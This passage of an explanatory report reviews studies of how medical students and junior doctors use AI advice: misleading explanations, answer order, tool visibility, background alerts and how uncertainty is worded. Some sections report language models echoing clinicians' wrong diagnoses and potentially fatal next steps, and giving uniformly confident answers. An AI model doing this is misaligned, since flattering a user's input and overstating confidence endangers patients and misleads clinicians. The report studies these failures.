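In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied people with even less experience. They gave 25 exam questions to 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital placements. A third of the students got no explanation, a third got correct AI explanations, and a third got explanations that the researchers had made plausible but wrong. Solan (2026) reports the main results in a news article on the trial.

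| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence (3-point scale) | Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Teng and colleagues conclude that false AI guidance harms novices more than correct guidance helps them. The evidence of harm is convincing, but the lack of benefit is hard to explain. Exam questions of this kind usually have about five options, so students without help barely did better than guessing. Those given misleading explanations chose the wrong answer the explanations supported about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If students followed explanations that readily, correct ones should have raised accuracy well above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations indicated an answer less clearly than the misleading ones did. Students in the prescribing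 experiment did benefit from correct explanations.

The confidence figures are the most relevant to whether someone calls a senior. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, warn that misleading explanations weaken the feeling of uncertainty that prompts a student to seek advice. They contrast the trial with a study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior students who used AI under supervision during a year of hospital placements. Students who used AI more went on to report a better understanding of it, and those with a better understanding went on to report more critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and they may have learned as much from the supervising senior as from the software.

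Students are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for one case before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse, and the weakest students gained most. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion with a teacher afterwards, which would let students find out. All the students heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show what effect the lecture had.

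### Writing down an answer first

A hospital can require first-year doctors to enter their own dose before the software shows one. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, participants commonly formed their own hypothesis before using AI to challenge it. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, argue that clinical judgement develops through awkward and often wrong first attempts, and that juniors who only edit an AI's answers will miss this practice.

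People seem to defer to AI more when they see its suggestion before making their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on skin disease, led by Orson Xu with nearly 800 participants, that found this effect even among physicians. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the users who deferred most were those who did worst without AI, and that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction with no explanation.

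A trial that compared the two orders directly found neither clearly better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote their own answers, pasted them into the AI and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also produce a comparison showing where the two analyses agreed and disagreed.

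Physicians averaged 75% before they had any AI help, 82% when they used the AI after giving their own answer, and 85% when they used it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. Answering before seeing the AI's output is meant to protect physicians from its errors, but no errors were planted in this study.

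The trial also exposed a problem with showing the AI a physician's answer. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of the AI's lists of diagnoses with the physicians' own. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. Physicians who took the overlap as confirmation were therefore partly seeing their own opinions repeated.

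Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much clinicians' mistakes carry over into AI recommendations. They ran 61 difficult published cases through 21 versions and settings of eight language models. When a clinician's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by almost 30 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinicians' suggested next steps that experts had judged potentially fatal, while one setting of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

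When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the clinician said she was not confident, or told the model that its user was inexperienced, three models recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses and still benefited from good input from experts. These changes did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal suggestions. Across all the models, running each case 20 times and keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, while retaining about 73% of the helpful steps.

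A hospital can avoid most of this by recording the doctor's dose without passing it to the model. The model then calculates its own dose, and the screen shows the two side by side. For the blood thinner, the form should also ask which kidney result she used and when the laboratory took it, because she has to open the results to enter the date. If she enters only a dose, she may well enter the full one, and the model's matching answer will reassure her.

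Writing an answer before seeing the AI's can't supply knowledge that a novice lacks. The junior anaesthetists tested by Yang and colleagues wrote down their plans first, yet missed most of the planted errors. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, drafted a care plan at 660 patient visits and revised each one after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated every patient independently, so the experiment did not affect anyone's care.

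The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the AI's feedback helpful. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. Academic doctors who only read the notes rated the revised plans more highly, which suggests that AI can improve how a plan reads more than the plan itself.

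In 77% of cases, the health workers said that outside the study they would have referred the patient to a physician. They seem to have known they needed help, even though they could not tell which of the AI's suggestions helped.

### Visible tool use

Some newer systems search guidelines or run a dose calculator and show the user each step. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Yan, Fang and colleagues examined whether this visible tool use deserves the trust it attracts. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases answered by one model with tools, the same model without them, and an older model. They judged the reasoning with visible tools trustworthy in 84% of cases and ranked that version's final answer first in 49%, compared with 32% for the version without tools.

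Some of this extra trust was deserved. Physicians ranked the tool-using model first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right. They also ranked it first in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong (23.9%), which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. Over-reliance on the version without tools was 27.4%, so the rate fell only slightly while trust rose a lot.

But doctors might rank an answer first among three without being willing to act on it, especially if all three are wrong. The tools also made the model more accurate, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of better answers. To separate them, researchers would have to show some doctors the answers with the steps and others the same answers without them. They should include first-year doctors, since this study had none. A junior doctor could check in the steps whether the dose calculator had used the admission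 result, but only if she thought to read that line.

### Checks that start without a request

Junior staff who believe an order is correct have no reason to ask the AI for a second opinion. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya have tried to solve this with AI Consult, the tool whose users reported high satisfaction in the survey described earlier. According to OpenAI, an early version gave a second opinion when a clinician wanted one. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* explains that the later version checks the clinician's notes in the background. The clinician still writes first, but the check runs even if she has no doubts.

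Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the later version in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). These officers also have a three-year diploma and often have no senior to consult. Experts gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of officers who had the AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients seen with AI and 2.0% of those seen without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

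Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most serious warnings, and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Neglecting good advice was a bigger problem for these clinicians than accepting bad advice, and training them to be sceptical could have made them neglect more of it.

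The alerts may also work as training. In the earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, clinicians with the tool became less likely over time to trigger a red alert with their first entry. They seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. An alert can also prompt a clinician to consult a human expert. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri told WNYC that she would have sent one child home without the tool's warning. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

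### What the AI should tell a junior doctor

Chatbot answers seldom include a warning that they may be unreliable. In an audit reported by PsyPost, researchers put 250 health questions to several chatbots. The answers were consistently confident, and there were only two refusals.

Making every answer more hesitant would be a poor remedy. *SimClinician* (2025), a paper on simulating how clinicians work with AI, cites evidence that assertive recommendations do better than cautious ones in medical tasks where the main danger is missing a case. Developers' published rules for their models try to balance assertiveness and caution. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for caution and stated uncertainty about details that could change a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's constitution calls for its Claude models to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and treats unnecessary caveats as a fault.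 These rules need more detail to be applied on a ward. For instance, the usual advice to consult a professional doesn't help a doctor, who needs to know which colleague to ring and about what.

Suppose the first-year doctor has entered her own dose and now sees the software's reply. A poor one might read:

> Recommended: full treatment dose, starting now. This dose is appropriate for the patient's weight and kidney function and follows current guidelines. Confidence: 98%. AI can make mistakes. Please check important information.

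A better one would give the same dose:

> The full dose fits the patient's weight and the kidney result from admission, but this calculation did not use any later result. If kidney function has fallen since then, the drug could build up at this dose and cause serious bleeding. Open the latest kidney result before you confirm. If it is worse, or if you can't find one, ring the senior on call or the pharmacist before giving the drug. Tell them the results you have and the dose you would choose.

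The 98% in the poor reply is the figure for a patient with stable kidneys. The warning at the end applies to every order, so it gives her nothing specific to look up. The software can give the better reply without having noticed the problem, because it only has to state which result it used and what finding would change its advice. A doctor who doesn't know that the drug builds up can still follow the instruction.

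The reply may also make the call less embarrassing, because she can tell the senior that the software instructed her to ring, and it has her propose her own dose.

If the software can find the evening's result, it should recalculate with it. The wording matters for information the software can't reach, such as a blood sample still in the laboratory or an old bleed that only the patient remembers. Developers can't list every such gap, so for each drug they would have to choose the few that most often change the dose.

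Telling juniors to ring only if the latest result is worse or missing limits the number of calls. In the earlier example, falling kidney function would prompt about 50 calls per 1,000 orders, and staff would find an error in half of those cases. If opening the latest result takes 20 seconds, checking all 1,000 takes less than six hours, spread over many shifts. The software could save more time by showing the instruction to check only when the result it used is more than a day old. A kidney specialist could probably do without the explanation, but she would still need the result's date.

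Xu, who led the skin disease experiment, told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes say plainly, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". This warning would be better than the one in the poor reply if it appeared only on doubtful answers, but the software would first have to identify those answers. Language models often report nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

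No published trial appears to have measured whether a reply like the better one prompts a junior to phone a colleague. This would be fairly simple to test in a simulation. Researchers could show first-year doctors the same wrong dose with one reply or the other, chosen at random, and count how many opened the latest result, how many rang a colleague and how many confirmed the order. They would also need to include correct orders, to see how many unnecessary calls and delays the better reply caused.
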